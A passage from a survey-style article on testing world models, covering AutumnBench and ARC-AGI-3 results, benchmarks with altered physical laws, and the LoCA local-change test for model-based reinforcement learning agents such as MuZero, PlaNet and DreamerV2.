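This was especially common in masked-frame prediction, where a contradiction should have been easy to interpret. The instructions state that the recording comes from the same world the model explored, so if a frame breaks one of the model's rules, that rule was wrong or incomplete from the start.

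For example, Warrier and colleagues print the scratchpad that Claude 4 Sonnet kept in a 16 × 16 world containing one blue cell. The world is stochastic, and objects in it move by themselves. Sonnet pressed the right arrow, and the cell moved left. After a few more presses, Sonnet wrote that the left arrow moves the cell right and the other three arrows move it left. At the left edge of the grid, the cell went back and forth whichever arrow Sonnet pressed. This suggested that the arrows might not control the cell at all, but Sonnet attributed it to the edge. Choosing the no-op a few times would have been a good check, but Sonnet's notes from exploration don't include one. Sonnet also clicked on several cells, saw no effect, and concluded that clicks do nothing.

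In the test recording, the blue cell moved down and then up while the player did nothing. Sonnet noted that this differed from the purely horizontal movement it had seen before. Over the next few frames, it proposed gravity, then an oscillation, then a steady climb. A mask then covered an 8 × 8 block of cells, and the player clicked three times inside it. When more blue cells appeared outside the mask, Sonnet wrote that the clicks seemed to be creating them. It chose an option because the blue cells in it matched the places where the player had clicked.

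The example fits the general finding only in part. Sonnet abandoned its rule that clicks do nothing and based its answer on the opposite, but it didn't account for the movement. It had noted the blue cell moving in frame after frame, so any cell created by a click would probably have moved by the final frame. Sonnet seems to have written down each observation without combining them into one set of rules. One scratchpad can't show how common either failure is.

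A wrong rule should be even more harmful in change detection, because an observation that contradicts it could mean either that the world's rule has changed or that the agent's rule was wrong all along. If Sonnet had taken the change-detection test in this world, the first vertical movement would have looked like a change, and reporting it would probably have earned zero. This may help explain the low scores on that test, although Warrier and colleagues don't report how many of the models' zeros came from early reports.

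### Models released since

Opus 4.6 is the newest model with a published AutumnBench score, and as of December 2026 it is several generations old. The published scores cover models from 2025 and early 2026, so the gap between people and the best current models may be much smaller.

Indirect evidence suggests which scores have probably risen. Warrier and colleagues compared the six models' results with their scores on other benchmarks, taken from public leaderboards in March 2026. Models with higher overall AutumnBench scores tended to score higher on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in software. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both benchmarks put the models in the same order. It was 0.99 for masked frames alone, 0.90 for planning and only 0.26 for change detection. Newer models are much better at programming, so they have probably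 improved at masked frames and planning too, although the comparison covers only six models. It gives little reason to expect a similar improvement in change detection.

Results have changed quickly on ARC-AGI-3, a related benchmark in which a model must also infer the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. In 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7 on games that are not fully public. Replays of these runs showed a common failure, labelled "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which the models identified which action had produced a change but could not turn that into a rule for the whole game. Sonnet's notes on the arrow keys show a similar difficulty, though in that case even the local effect was doubtful.

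Later models did far better on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported a large lead for Claude Opus 5 over the other two models. The official scores count only the language model's own performance, and additional software can improve results further. In July, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) reported that a coding agent had left almost no room for improvement on the benchmark's public games.

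Rodionov limits this result to the public games, because the model was released after them and had not yet been tested on the hidden ones. Its training data may have included the games or discussions of them. A new AutumnBench score would raise the same doubt, since the published programs contain most of what an agent is supposed to discover by exploring. Warrier and colleagues keep some of the problems private for this reason.

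## Changing the transition rules

AutumnBench's change-detection test scores an agent on noticing that a rule has changed. More often, testers score how well the agent acts or predicts under the new rule. They change part of the transition function but keep the environment's appearance the same, so the agent can discover the change only from how things move and interact.

The simplest change is to a physical parameter, such as gravity, mass or friction. In a kitchen, for example, a tester can make a burner heat twice as fast. They can also replace a rule, so that turning the knob up lowers the flame, or add one, so that the oven switches off whenever someone opens the fridge.

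### When an error counts against the agent

An agent that has learned the old rule perfectly will still make errors immediately after a hidden change. To partly distinguish it from an agent that learned the old rule badly, the tester can calculate the errors that the old rule would produce. If the agent's errors match these, it has probably learned the old rule.

Irpan and Song's two fixes are to tell the agent the new value or to let it work the value out from recent history. The first suits a language model, which can read that a table's friction has halved, but a network trained at one level of friction usually has no input for that value. The second requires an agent with some memory, because it has to work out the friction from a few pushes.

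The tester can also ask about something that the change leaves alone. A dropped block falls just as fast above a slippery table as above a rough one, so the agent doesn't need to know about the change to answer correctly. If it starts to get falling wrong, it has linked two things that are separate in the environment. (A related test changes the rules in only one region and scores the agent elsewhere.)

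### Inside and outside the trained range

Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *CausalWorld*, built a simulator for changing such parameters one at a time. A three-fingered robot moves blocks to fill a target shape, and its score is the fraction of the shape that the blocks fill. The tester can set gravity, friction, masses, sizes, colours and positions separately, even partway through an episode. Each variable has a range A, meant for training, and a range B that lies outside it:

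| Parameter | Range A | Range B |
|---|---|---|
| Downward gravity | 7 to 10 | 4 to 7 |
| Floor friction | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Block mass | 0.015 to 0.045 | 0.045 to 0.1 |

To test whether a model can extrapolate along one parameter, the tester draws that parameter's value from outside the training range and keeps all the other parameters within their training ranges. Using an unseen value within the training range tests interpolation instead.

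Testing a model on a parameter value between those it trained on can make it look better than it is. Suppose a model trains equally on two floors that look the same but have friction coefficients of 0.3 and 0.6. A block pushed to a speed of 2 metres per second slides v²/2μg, where v is speed, μ is friction and g is gravity, which gives 68 cm on the first floor and 34 cm on the second. If the model's only input is the present state, nothing in that input distinguishes the floors. The prediction with the lowest squared error is then the average, 51 cm, which is wrong on both. But a block on a test floor with friction 0.4 does slide 51 cm, so the model would be right there without having learned how friction affects the distance.

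A model that represents friction can do better once it has watched a block slide. For a hidden parameter θ, the ideal prediction is

predicted outcome = Σ p(θ | h) · T(s, a, θ), summed over the possible values of θ

where h is the history of observations and actions, p(θ | h) is the probability of each value given that history, and T(s, a, θ) is the outcome of action a in state s under that value. A model that has averaged over the parameter uses the same weights whatever the history. Before the first slide, both kinds of model should predict 51 cm, so the tester can't distinguish them without first providing some evidence about the floor.

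The table shows what three models would predict after observing one gentler push. The second model can only identify which of the two training floors is the better match.

| Friction | Actual slide | Has averaged | Picks the closest training floor | Represents friction as a quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (trained) | 68 cm | 51 cm | 68 cm | 68 cm |
| 0.45 (interpolation) | 45 cm | 51 cm | 34 cm | 45 cm |
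| 0.6 (trained) | 34 cm | 51 cm | 34 cm | 34 cm |
| 0.8 (extrapolation) | 25 cm | 51 cm | 34 cm | 25 cm |

In the middle of the range, the averaging model is only 6 cm out and is more accurate than the model that can tell the training floors apart. Its weakness is clearest at the edges of the range and beyond. A more direct check is to give a model the same block, speed and position after two different histories, one from a slippery floor and one from a rough floor. If the prediction is the same both times, the model is not using the information about friction in the histories.

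*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) describes a model designed to represent the parameter that changes the transition rules. A recurrent network compresses the history into a latent state, so that each parameter setting has its own region of the latent space and a single predictor covers them all. The paper's theory assumes that this encoding works, so a tester would still have to check it in a trained model.

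In their own experiments, Ahmed and colleagues trained 180 agents without an explicit world model, using three learning algorithms, four tasks, five random seeds and three training regimes. In the first regime, nothing varied between episodes. In the second, only the goal varied. In the third, every variable took a random value from range A at the start of each episode. They then scored the agents under 12 protocols, some of which varied block mass or floor friction.

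In the pushing task, agents handled new goal positions only if the goals had varied in training. They handled new starting positions for the block even when these had not varied in training, probably because they had pushed the block all over the floor while learning. Agents trained with everything varying learned almost nothing, even after 100 million steps.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest that these agents may have needed more training, or that no single strategy works for every setting. The agents could not see the parameters, so they had to find behaviour that suited every setting, much as the averaging model has to give one distance for both floors. The experiment doesn't show that hidden physics was the cause, though, because sizes, colours and goals also varied.

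### A world model under a new gravity

A model trained at a single setting has no other settings to average over, and nothing in its training data shows that the parameter can vary. In *DWM*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested such models on a task called PushT-W. The agent slides a T-shaped block onto a target while a constant pull, which they call gravity, drags the block across the surface even when the agent does nothing. They trained the models with a pull of (45, 25), where the numbers give its strength along two axes, and tested them at (90, 0) and (0, 45). Both tests change the pull's direction as well as its strength.

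The baseline, LeWM, is a latent world model with a separate planner. During training, DWM adds a second output that must stay the same when a different action is substituted. This output should therefore capture only what would happen whatever the agent did, such as the block's slide under gravity. Subtracting this output from the full prediction leaves the part due to the action.

This action part barely changed with gravity. Its cosine similarity between the trained and new settings was 0.9991, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. The action part represents the difference a push makes, which the new gravity should leave mostly unchanged. A planner also needs the model to predict the new slide correctly, which this comparison doesn't test.

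The planning results were much less impressive, and mainly show that neither model got measurably worse at the new gravities. DWM succeeded in 44% of attempts at both the trained gravity and the new ones. LeWM went from 32% to 30%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance with only 50 start and goal pairs and three runs of the planner on each. Zhang and colleagues take DWM's 14-point lead at the new gravities as evidence that it has learned something independent of gravity, but it already led by 12 points at the trained gravity.

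One possible reason is that both models receive the last three observations, which contain some evidence of how the block is now sliding. The planner also replans after each action, so it can correct some errors. Neither explanation requires the models to represent gravity.

Adding gravity mattered far more than changing it, since LeWM succeeded in 94% of attempts on the ordinary version of the task, which has no gravity. It did not help to add training data in which the agent did nothing and the block moved under gravity alone. DWM's one-step prediction error at the trained gravity was 90% lower than LeWM's, but its success rate was only 12 percentage points higher.

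### Language models in worlds with altered laws

Language models have already learned about ordinary physics from text, so a tester can change a physical law without first training them on the ordinary ones. *Gravity-Bench-v1*, for example, includes cases where gravity departs from real physics.

Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, altered 12 known laws to make 108 new ones, for example by turning a square into a cube or an addition into a multiplication. The model runs experiments by choosing inputs, such as two masses and the distance between them, and reading off the result. It then submits an equation, which counts as correct if it has the right structure. Each law appears alone and in two larger systems, where other equations, which the model is given, lie between the law and the measurements. GPT-5, the best of the 11 models, averaged 72.9%:

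| GPT-5's accuracy | Easy law | Medium law | Hard law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law alone | 92.4% | 91.7% | 83.3% |
| Simple system | 94.4% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| Complex system | 68.8% | 47.2% | 29.9% |

The harder laws are further from the familiar ones, but GPT-5 scored only nine points lower on them when the law was presented on its own. Its main difficulty was separating an unfamiliar law from everything else that affected the measurements. Access to a code interpreter helped weak models but hurt some stronger ones, and Zheng and colleagues attribute the harm to settling on an equation too early and refining it. Those models date from 2025. In *Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI* (2026), two newer models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, scored 47% and 54% with some learned guidance and at most 12 turns per task.

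NewtonBench gives models the relevant variables. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) leaves more for them to work out. Models place test particles in worlds with unusual forces, observe how the particles move, and propose a law. Part of the score depends on how well that law predicts the paths of new particles, which tests a world model more directly than checking the form of an equation.

All these models know that there is a law to find. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, took this information away. Their test, LongChang, puts a model in a simulated room with balls and boxes, and the prompt tells it only to explore freely and report what it learns. One scene has ordinary physics, and 14 others each have one altered law. For example:

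- Heavier objects fall more slowly, with an acceleration proportional to 1/√mass.
- Gravity rises and falls by 30% in a six-second cycle.
- The red and blue balls jump upwards every third time they touch.
- A steady force drives the red ball north, but stops for ten seconds whenever the model pushes or throws anything.

The model has up to 100 turns to push, throw, hold and release objects, or build apparatus such as a pendulum. Another language model then judges the first model's report. The report counts as a discovery only if it gives the complete law, including when it applies, and the recorded experiments support its claims.

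GPT-6-Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs (7 of 42), and the other 11 models made none. Part of this difference comes from the standard of reporting, because a discovery also had to pass a check on evidence. Claude Opus 5 identified the law correctly in 16.7% of its runs, close to GPT-6-Astra's 19.0%, but none of its reports passed that check. The correctness figures are more relevant to whether a model worked out the new rule.

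Requiring a complete law also means that partial success counts as failure. In one scene, GPT-6-Astra established that the red balls it tested attract each other, but this counted as a failure because it did not establish how the force depends on distance.

Only some models investigated when they saw the effect of an altered law. In the scene with the northward force, the red ball started moving while GPT-6-Astra was holding the blue one. GPT-6-Astra postponed its planned experiment, measured the delay before the ball moved, and found that any push reset that delay. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its plan.

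GPT-6-Astra also designed experiments that could distinguish between rival explanations. When a red ball and a blue ball collided, each took the other's colour. This could mean that colliding balls swap colours, or that each ball flips between red and blue. GPT-6-Astra then made two red balls collide, because a swap would leave both red and a flip would turn both blue. Both stayed red, which is consistent with a swap.

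In the scene with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 13 of 36 reports (36.1%) for claiming altered laws or giving unsupported explanations. DeepSeek-Flash reported that a grey tile had low friction, on the grounds that a ball travelled further on it after an equal push. But the ball was already moving before each push, so its starting speed could explain the difference. Without this control scene, a model that reported altered physics in every scene would appear better at detecting altered laws than it is.

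### Telling the model what has changed

Yang and colleagues also told GPT-6-Astra that there might be rules beyond ordinary physics and gave it a clue for each scene. Its discovery rate rose from 16.7% to 28.6%, and it used fewer turns. Some of the earlier failures therefore came from not knowing what to look for, although the experiment does not separate the effect of the warning from that of the clue. Raising the limit from 100 to 500 turns did not produce a similar improvement, because GPT-6-Astra usually stopped after about 40.

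Even a complete statement of the rules may not be enough. *SCRATCHWORLD* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) tested seven models on programs written in Scratch, a visual programming language. In one program, a basket catches falling apples, each catch adds a point, and the game speeds up when the score reaches a target. The model is given the current state and an action, and predicts which values will change and what they will become. Models lose marks both for missing changes and for predicting changes that don't happen.

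The best model scored 30.0% on small programs built for the test when the programs were hidden. Showing the models the program raised every score by 22 to 52 points, but the best score was still only 55.4%. These figures come from only 17 cases, and the models could not run the program, though doing so would have given the right answer every time. The results suggest that a model can be shown the correct rule and still make mistakes in working out what follows from it.

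Lin and Zhang also changed one thing about each program or situation and asked for the new outcome. Some of these interventions altered a rule, such as the score at which the game speeds up, while others altered a variable, a position or an action. The scores combine all of them, so they are only indirect evidence about changed rules. In 33 cases something changed, and in 127 the correct answer was that nothing did:

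| Model | Score when something changed | Accuracy when nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 40.4% | 37.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.3% | 85.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19.7% | 100% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 100% on questions about what an intervention leaves unchanged, but a program that always answered "no change" would score the same. These questions are therefore useful only alongside questions about what the intervention changes.

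Knowing the new physics may help even less when the task is to build something. *PACE-Bench* (Zhan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models a working design, such as a vehicle that drives well on rough ground, and then changed the physics so that the design failed, for example by turning the ground to ice. The model had 20 attempts to repair the design and received a report after each on what had gone wrong. Zhan and colleagues made sure that all 144 altered versions could be solved. GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% of the 24 versions it attempted.

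Zhan and colleagues tested three smaller models both with the change hidden and with the exact new values disclosed. Disclosure helped the smallest model, but the best result was 14.6% with disclosure and 17.9% without. With about 48 versions in the comparison, that difference is one or two versions. They conclude that redesigning a mechanism is harder than inferring what has changed. This fits their results for small models, but they did not run the comparison on GPT-5.5 or other frontier models.

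A failed repair is therefore weak evidence of whether the model represented the new physics correctly. A tester could learn more by having it predict, before the first attempt, how the old design will fail.

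## Changing one place and testing everywhere else

A cook who finds the oven broken will stop marinating meat for a roast, although nothing about marinating has changed. The broken oven affects what the cook should do elsewhere in the kitchen, hours before it would be needed.

Psychologists have long used this kind of adjustment to find out whether an animal has a model of its surroundings. They change something in one place, let the animal experience only that place, and watch what it does elsewhere. Some researchers now test reinforcement-learning agents the same way. The agent experiences the change, unlike in a zero-shot test, but gets no practice at the decisions that count towards its score.

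### Latent learning, detours and revaluation

In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of rats through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every time, and another never did. The third first found food on day 11. Almost at once, these rats made as few wrong turns as the first group. They must have learned the layout while wandering without a reward, which Tolman called latent learning. In detour experiments, researchers block a route the animal has learned and test whether it switches straight to the best remaining one.

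*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) treats both experiments as local changes to an environment. Latent learning changes the reward in one place, and a detour changes a transition in one place. The paper compares how two kinds of learner should respond. A model-free learner stores a value for each place, which is the total reward it expects from there onwards. It corrects these values only by travelling through the places concerned. A model-based learner stores the immediate result of each action and calculates values by chaining these results together.

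Once a model-based learner has seen the change, it can choose correctly from anywhere. A model-free learner must travel from the starting point to the place that changed before it can do so. Russek and colleagues stress that this difference is in kind, not in learning speed. However fast it learns, a model-free learner should still fail on its first attempt.

Some learners fall in between. The successor representation stores, for each place s, how often the learner expects to visit every other place s′ later on, with distant visits counting for less. If M(s, s′) is that number and R(s′) is the reward at s′, the value of s is

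V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · R(s′), summed over all places s′

The learner only has to update R when a reward changes, and every value changes with it. But a changed transition makes M out of date, and the learner has to travel the new routes to correct it.

Psychologists have looked for this asymmetry in people, using a design that *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes. Each person watches two sequences of three pictures. Suppose that A1 → A2 → A3 ends with £10, and B1 → B2 → B3 with £1. In the next phase, the sequences start from the middle pictures, and one of two things has changed:

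- In reward revaluation, A3 now pays £1 and B3 pays £10.
- In transition revaluation, A2 now leads to B3, and B2 to A3.

After either change, B1 is the better place to start, but the person hasn't seen A1 or B1 since then. The experimenter then asks which of the two they prefer. In both cases, a model-free learner will still choose A1 and a model-based learner will choose B1. A learner with a successor representation will switch to B1 after the reward change but not after the transition change, because it still has A1 stored as leading to A3.

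In an experiment from 2017, 58 people played twenty games of this kind. Their preferences moved towards the better start after either change, but significantly more after the reward change. They also took longer to answer after the transition change. None of the three learners would behave like this alone, but a mixture of the model-based learner and the successor representation fits the results.

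People might instead be fully model-based but slower to learn new transitions than new rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* includes simulations of such a learner. A second experiment in 2017 tested this explanation. People chose a path through the rooms of a castle, and then a large new reward changed which exit from one of the middle rooms was best. Only a reward had changed, but a successor representation learned on the old route would not reflect the change in the best route. People switched about as often as after a transition change, and less often than after a plain reward change, so slow learning of transitions can't be the whole explanation.

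A changed reward is therefore a more demanding test of a machine if the agent needs a new route to respond to it. The best-known version of the test for reinforcement-learning agents requires one.

### Two goals and a one-way boundary

The Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test comes from van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*. Its environment has two places where an episode ends, T1 and T2, at opposite ends. Around T1 is a zone that the agent can enter but not leave. Only T1 and T2 give any reward. The test has three phases:

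1. The agent trains from starting points all over the environment. T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2.
2. The reward at T1 falls to 1, and T2 still pays 2. The agent now starts only inside the zone around T1, so it experiences the new reward but nothing outside the zone.
3. The rewards stay as they were in phase 2, and the agent again trains from starting points everywhere.

Nobody tells the agent that a reward has changed.

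This one change reverses the right choice almost everywhere. One of the environments is a grid of 25 × 4 cells with a discount factor of 0.97, so a reward d steps away is multiplied by 0.97^d. Since 0.97²³ is just under a half, the agent should go to T1 in phase 1 unless T1 is at least 23 steps further away than T2. After the change, it should go to T2 unless T2 is at least 23 steps further away than T1. Neither exception applies in most of the grid, so an agent that was heading for T1 should now head for T2.

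In the original version, the tester scores the agent only in phase 3. At regular intervals, the tester pauses learning, starts the agent roughly midway between T1 and T2, and records the fraction f of episodes in which it reaches T2 within a time limit. The score is

LoCA regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) · Δ

where fᵢ is the fraction at the i-th evaluation and Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. An agent that always reaches T2 from the beginning of phase 3 has a regret of 0. If the fractions are 0, 0.5 and then always 1, with 1,000 steps between evaluations, the regret is 1,500.

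Van Seijen and colleagues first tried the measure on simple agents that store everything in tables. They compared each agent's LoCA regret with its regret when it learned the new task from scratch:

| Agent | Regret from scratch (thousands) | LoCA regret (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Learns a model, plans fully at every step | 7.3 | 0 |
| The same, with five times as many states because of an irrelevant variable | 33.0 | 0 |
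| Learns a model, updates the value of the current state only | 10.3 | 1.7 |
| Sarsa (model-free) | 30.1 | 14.9 |
| Q-learning (model-free) | 68.3 | 39.5 |

Sarsa and the model-based agent with the irrelevant variable learn from scratch at about the same speed, so an ordinary learning curve would hardly distinguish them. The LoCA regret separates them because the model-based agent needs no further training in phase 3.

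They then tested MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model and searches through it for good actions, and which held the best results on Atari games at the time. The task was a version of Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was the bottom, at almost zero speed. MuZero's best LoCA regret was 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa. MuZero therefore adapted to the change better than Sarsa, but fell short of the ideal score of 0 on a much simpler task than most Atari games. Another model-based agent, PlaNet, never learned the task well enough to receive a score.

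### From a regret to a verdict

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) replaced the regret measure because it had several weaknesses. The measure depended on arbitrary settings, such as the time limit and the exact starting area. Also, in a stochastic environment, even a perfect agent will sometimes end up at T1 by accident, so its regret may not be 0.

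Their main objection was that the regret measures learning in phase 3, where the agent can travel everywhere again. Almost any reinforcement-learning agent can adapt under those conditions, and it will adapt faster if it explores well or has a good representation of the state. A regret of 0 is informative, but the difference between 2,000 and 7,000 may have little to do with the agent's model.

The new version measures the average return from starting points across the environment, during all three phases, and compares it with the best possible. It gives one of three results:

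- The agent is adaptive if it gets close to the best return in both phase 1 and phase 2.
- It is non-adaptive if it does so in phase 1 but not in phase 2.
- There is no verdict if it never does so in phase 1.

The requirement for phase 1 excludes agents that do well in phase 2 by luck. In one experiment, an agent that explored too little usually found only T2 in phase 1. T2 became the better goal in phase 2, so the agent did well without changing anything.

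Phase 3 is now optional, but it helps explain failures. If an agent still does badly after long training in this phase, it may be unable to learn the new task at all, or its learning rate may have fallen too low to learn anything new.

A yes-or-no verdict also discards information. In the table above, the agent that updates only the current state recovers with about a ninth of Sarsa's regret, but both would count as non-adaptive. Wan and colleagues accept this because they doubt that speed in phase 3 is good evidence of model-based learning.

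### A correct model that planning does not use

To show how little phase 1 says about phase 2, Wan and colleagues compared three model-based agents in the grid, where a quarter of moves now went in a random direction. At each time step, each agent plans by updating the value of a single state. For the two agents with a one-step model, the update is

V(s) ← max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

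where r and p are the learned rewards and transition probabilities, and γ is the discount factor. The agents differ in only one or two respects:

| Agent | What its model predicts | Which state it updates | Adapts in phase 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| mb-1-r | One step ahead | Any state, at random | Yes |
| mb-1-c | One step ahead | The current state | No |
| mb-2-r | Two steps ahead | Any state, at random | No |

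All three performed about equally well in phase 1, so their scores there gave no hint of what would follow.

The failure of mb-1-c is the most instructive because its model is correct. By the end of phase 2, it has learned that the reward at T1 is now 1, and its knowledge of the rest of the grid, including the reward at T2, is still accurate. But it updates the value of a state only while it is in that state, and in phase 2 it never leaves the zone around T1. The values outside the zone therefore still reflect the old T1 reward of 4.

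In phase 2, mb-1-c even scored below Sarsa. Sarsa kept going to T1 and collected the reduced reward of 1, while mb-1-c mostly moved back and forth until time ran out. This is probably because the stored values were still close to 4 just outside the zone but had fallen to about 1 just inside. An agent that follows these values will approach the zone and then avoid entering it.

A low score after a local change doesn't show that the agent's model is wrong. If the model is explicit, the tester can check its predictions at T1, at T2 and along the way. If these are right, the fault is in the agent's planning. If the model is implicit, the low score could come from either the model or the planning.

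The model of mb-2-r does contain an error. It predicts where the agent will be in two steps using only the current state and the next action, so the prediction also depends on what the agent usually does on the second step. During phase 1, the agent learned to head for T1. If it steps towards T2, the model predicts that the next step will bring it back, so planning with this model finds no good route to T2. The successor representation has the same weakness because it also stores where the old routes lead.

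Van Seijen and colleagues had already found that looking further ahead in this way helps with a single task but hurts adaptation. A five-step model learned from scratch with less regret than a one-step model (34,500 against 43,000). Its LoCA regret was 34,800, about the same as when it learned from scratch, so the training in phases 1 and 2 had given it no advantage. The one-step model's LoCA regret was 1,700.

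MuZero probably fails in part for the same reason as mb-1-c. It uses its model to look a few steps ahead and relies on a separate value network for everything beyond that. It trains this network partly on targets that it calculated and stored when it visited each state. It visits no states outside the zone during phase 2, so the stored targets for those states still reflect the old reward. Wan and colleagues inferred this explanation from MuZero's design and did not test it by changing the program.

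They ran such a test on linear Dyna, an older algorithm that learns a simple model and uses it to improve its values. The original algorithm planned from states that never occur in the environment, and it failed in phase 2 of Mountain Car. When they changed it to plan from states the car had visited, its return came close to the best possible. The revised algorithm needed a large store of these states, because a small one soon filled with states from the zone around T1.

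### Models that keep the old reward or forget the rest

PlaNet and its successor DreamerV2 failed for a different reason. Wan and colleagues tested them on a task in which the agent sees only small images and has to move a two-jointed arm to one of two targets in opposite corners. Both agents learn by repeatedly sampling from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. Neither adapted in phase 2, and this failure can be explained by their learned predictions of reward.

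When the agents kept all their old experience, the buffer still held many samples in which T1 gave a reward of 4. The model averaged these with the new samples and overestimated the reward. In a later experiment with DreamerV2, the model predicted a reward of about 2.5 for T1 at the end of phase 2, when the true reward was 1. Since the reward at T2 was only 2, even perfect planning with this model would have sent the arm to T1. Longer training in phase 3 did not correct the problem.

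Clearing the buffer at the start of phase 2 caused the opposite problem. The model learned the correct reward for T1 but lost its predictions for the rest of the environment, because it no longer received examples from there. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. A medium-sized buffer did not solve the problem either. Wan and colleagues tried many buffer sizes with a neural version of Dyna, and none performed well.

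An agent with one of these models would fail however well it planned, but mb-1-c fails even though its model is correct. We can't tell these two kinds of failure apart from the phase 2 score.

### Two repairs

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues solved the problem for these tasks in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) by changing which samples the agent deletes. An ordinary buffer deletes its oldest sample when it is full, wherever that sample came from, while theirs deletes the oldest sample from the same neighbourhood as the new one. In phase 2, new experience near T1 therefore replaces old experience from there, and the buffer keeps the samples from everywhere else.

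The agent has to learn which states are neighbours. While it explores at random early in training, a network learns to give similar codes to states that are one action apart and different codes to other states. Two states count as neighbours if the distance between their codes is below a threshold.

With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and the neural version of Dyna all came close to the best return in phase 2. In Mountain Car, the new buffer held about 30,000 samples, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary one. PlaNet and DreamerV2 still chose actions in their usual ways, so the result supports the diagnosis that the fault lay in their models.

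The same experiments also show that an agent can seem adaptive if the test ends too early. In a small grid world, two agents with very large ordinary buffers came close to the best return early in phase 2. At that point, new samples from T1 outnumbered the outdated ones, but the buffers still held experience from the rest of the grid. As new samples replaced that experience, performance fell again.

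Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues describe LoCA as an analytical tool for isolating one ability, not a benchmark of general competence. They caution that their result comes from a task where only rewards changed and the arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target. On longer tasks, DreamerV2's planning might fail even with an accurate model. If transitions changed too, neighbouring states might stop being neighbours, and the agent would have to relearn the neighbourhoods.

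*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) splits the world model into parts. The agent groups states by the reward they give and, in the simplest version, trains a separate model for each group. When a reward looks anomalous, the agent discards the old data for that group and retrains only that group's part of the model. Dyna, PlaNet and Dreamer all adapted much faster with this method than with the local-forgetting buffer.

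The method suits the test unusually well. In every run, the agent found three groups that matched the regions LoCA defines: T1, T2 and everywhere else. LoCA's main change is to the reward in one of these regions. An environment would be harder to divide this way if its rewards varied gradually, or if the important change were to something other than the reward.

Alver and colleagues also made two harder versions of the test. LoCA1 adds random noise to every reward. LoCA2 keeps the noise and adds a 20% chance of slipping in the zone around T1 during phase 2. The agents with partial models adapted in both.

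But LoCA2 is a weak test of whether an agent can use a changed transition. The reward at T1 falls at the same time, so an agent outside the zone should go to T2 whether or not it knows the zone is slippery. One of the successful agents adapted even though it could not have learned that the zone had become slippery. To save memory, it uses a single model with separate reward predictions for each group, and after detecting a change, it updates only the reward prediction for the affected group.

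A closer equivalent of Tolman's detour would keep both rewards the same and block the last step to T1. The agent would discover the barrier from inside the zone, and the tester would then check whether the agent heads for T2 from everywhere else.

### Later world-model agents

PlaNet and DreamerV2 are old, so their failures are weak evidence about current agents. Later experiments with DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, address parts of the same question. In *Mars* (2024), altering the terrain of a survival game cut DreamerV3's average reward from 11.5 to 5.3, but those changes affect the whole world rather than one place.

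*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) comes closer by changing one part of a simulated body while a trained DreamerV3 agent was controlling it. In a task where a robotic arm has to fetch a ball, a local change had little or no effect on measurements elsewhere on the arm, such as the rotation of the wrist. The model's predictions can therefore show roughly where a change occurred. The experiment did not test whether the agent would then choose better actions in situations it had not yet revisited.

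*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) measures adaptation in a small real car. After a single change to how the car drives, the agent needed about 10,000 further training steps, compared with about 40,000 when it moved from a simulator to the real car. This is closer to phase 3 of LoCA than to phase 2, because the agent could practise driving the changed car. A tester could approximate phase 2 by making one bend slippery, letting the agent drive only on that bend, and then checking whether it brakes earlier on the straight leading to it.

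## Changing states: unfamiliar situations, edited games and new levels

After a hidden rule change, even an agent that knew the old rule perfectly will make mistakes at first. A tester can avoid this by keeping the rules the same and starting the agent in a state it has never been in. For example, a cook who has always started a stew from cold might find it already boiling. The stew still behaves as it did before, so a cook who understands the kitchen should know what to do immediately. Failure in such a state is more direct evidence of a flaw in what the agent has learned, as long as the new state is no harder than the old ones.

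### States that the agent, another player or nobody could reach

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort states by whether play could lead to them from the normal starting point:

- On-policy states are those that the trained agent reaches by following its own policy.
- Off-policy states are those that the agent's policy doesn't reach but another policy would.
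- Unreachable states are those that no policy reaches, although the transition function still determines what happens next.

A cook who always keeps the flame low will see a simmering stew (an on-policy state) but never a burnt one (an off-policy state), which a careless cook would soon produce. A stew boiling on a burner that nobody has ever lit is an unreachable state in that kitchen, but the same rules still apply to it, so it will cool down.

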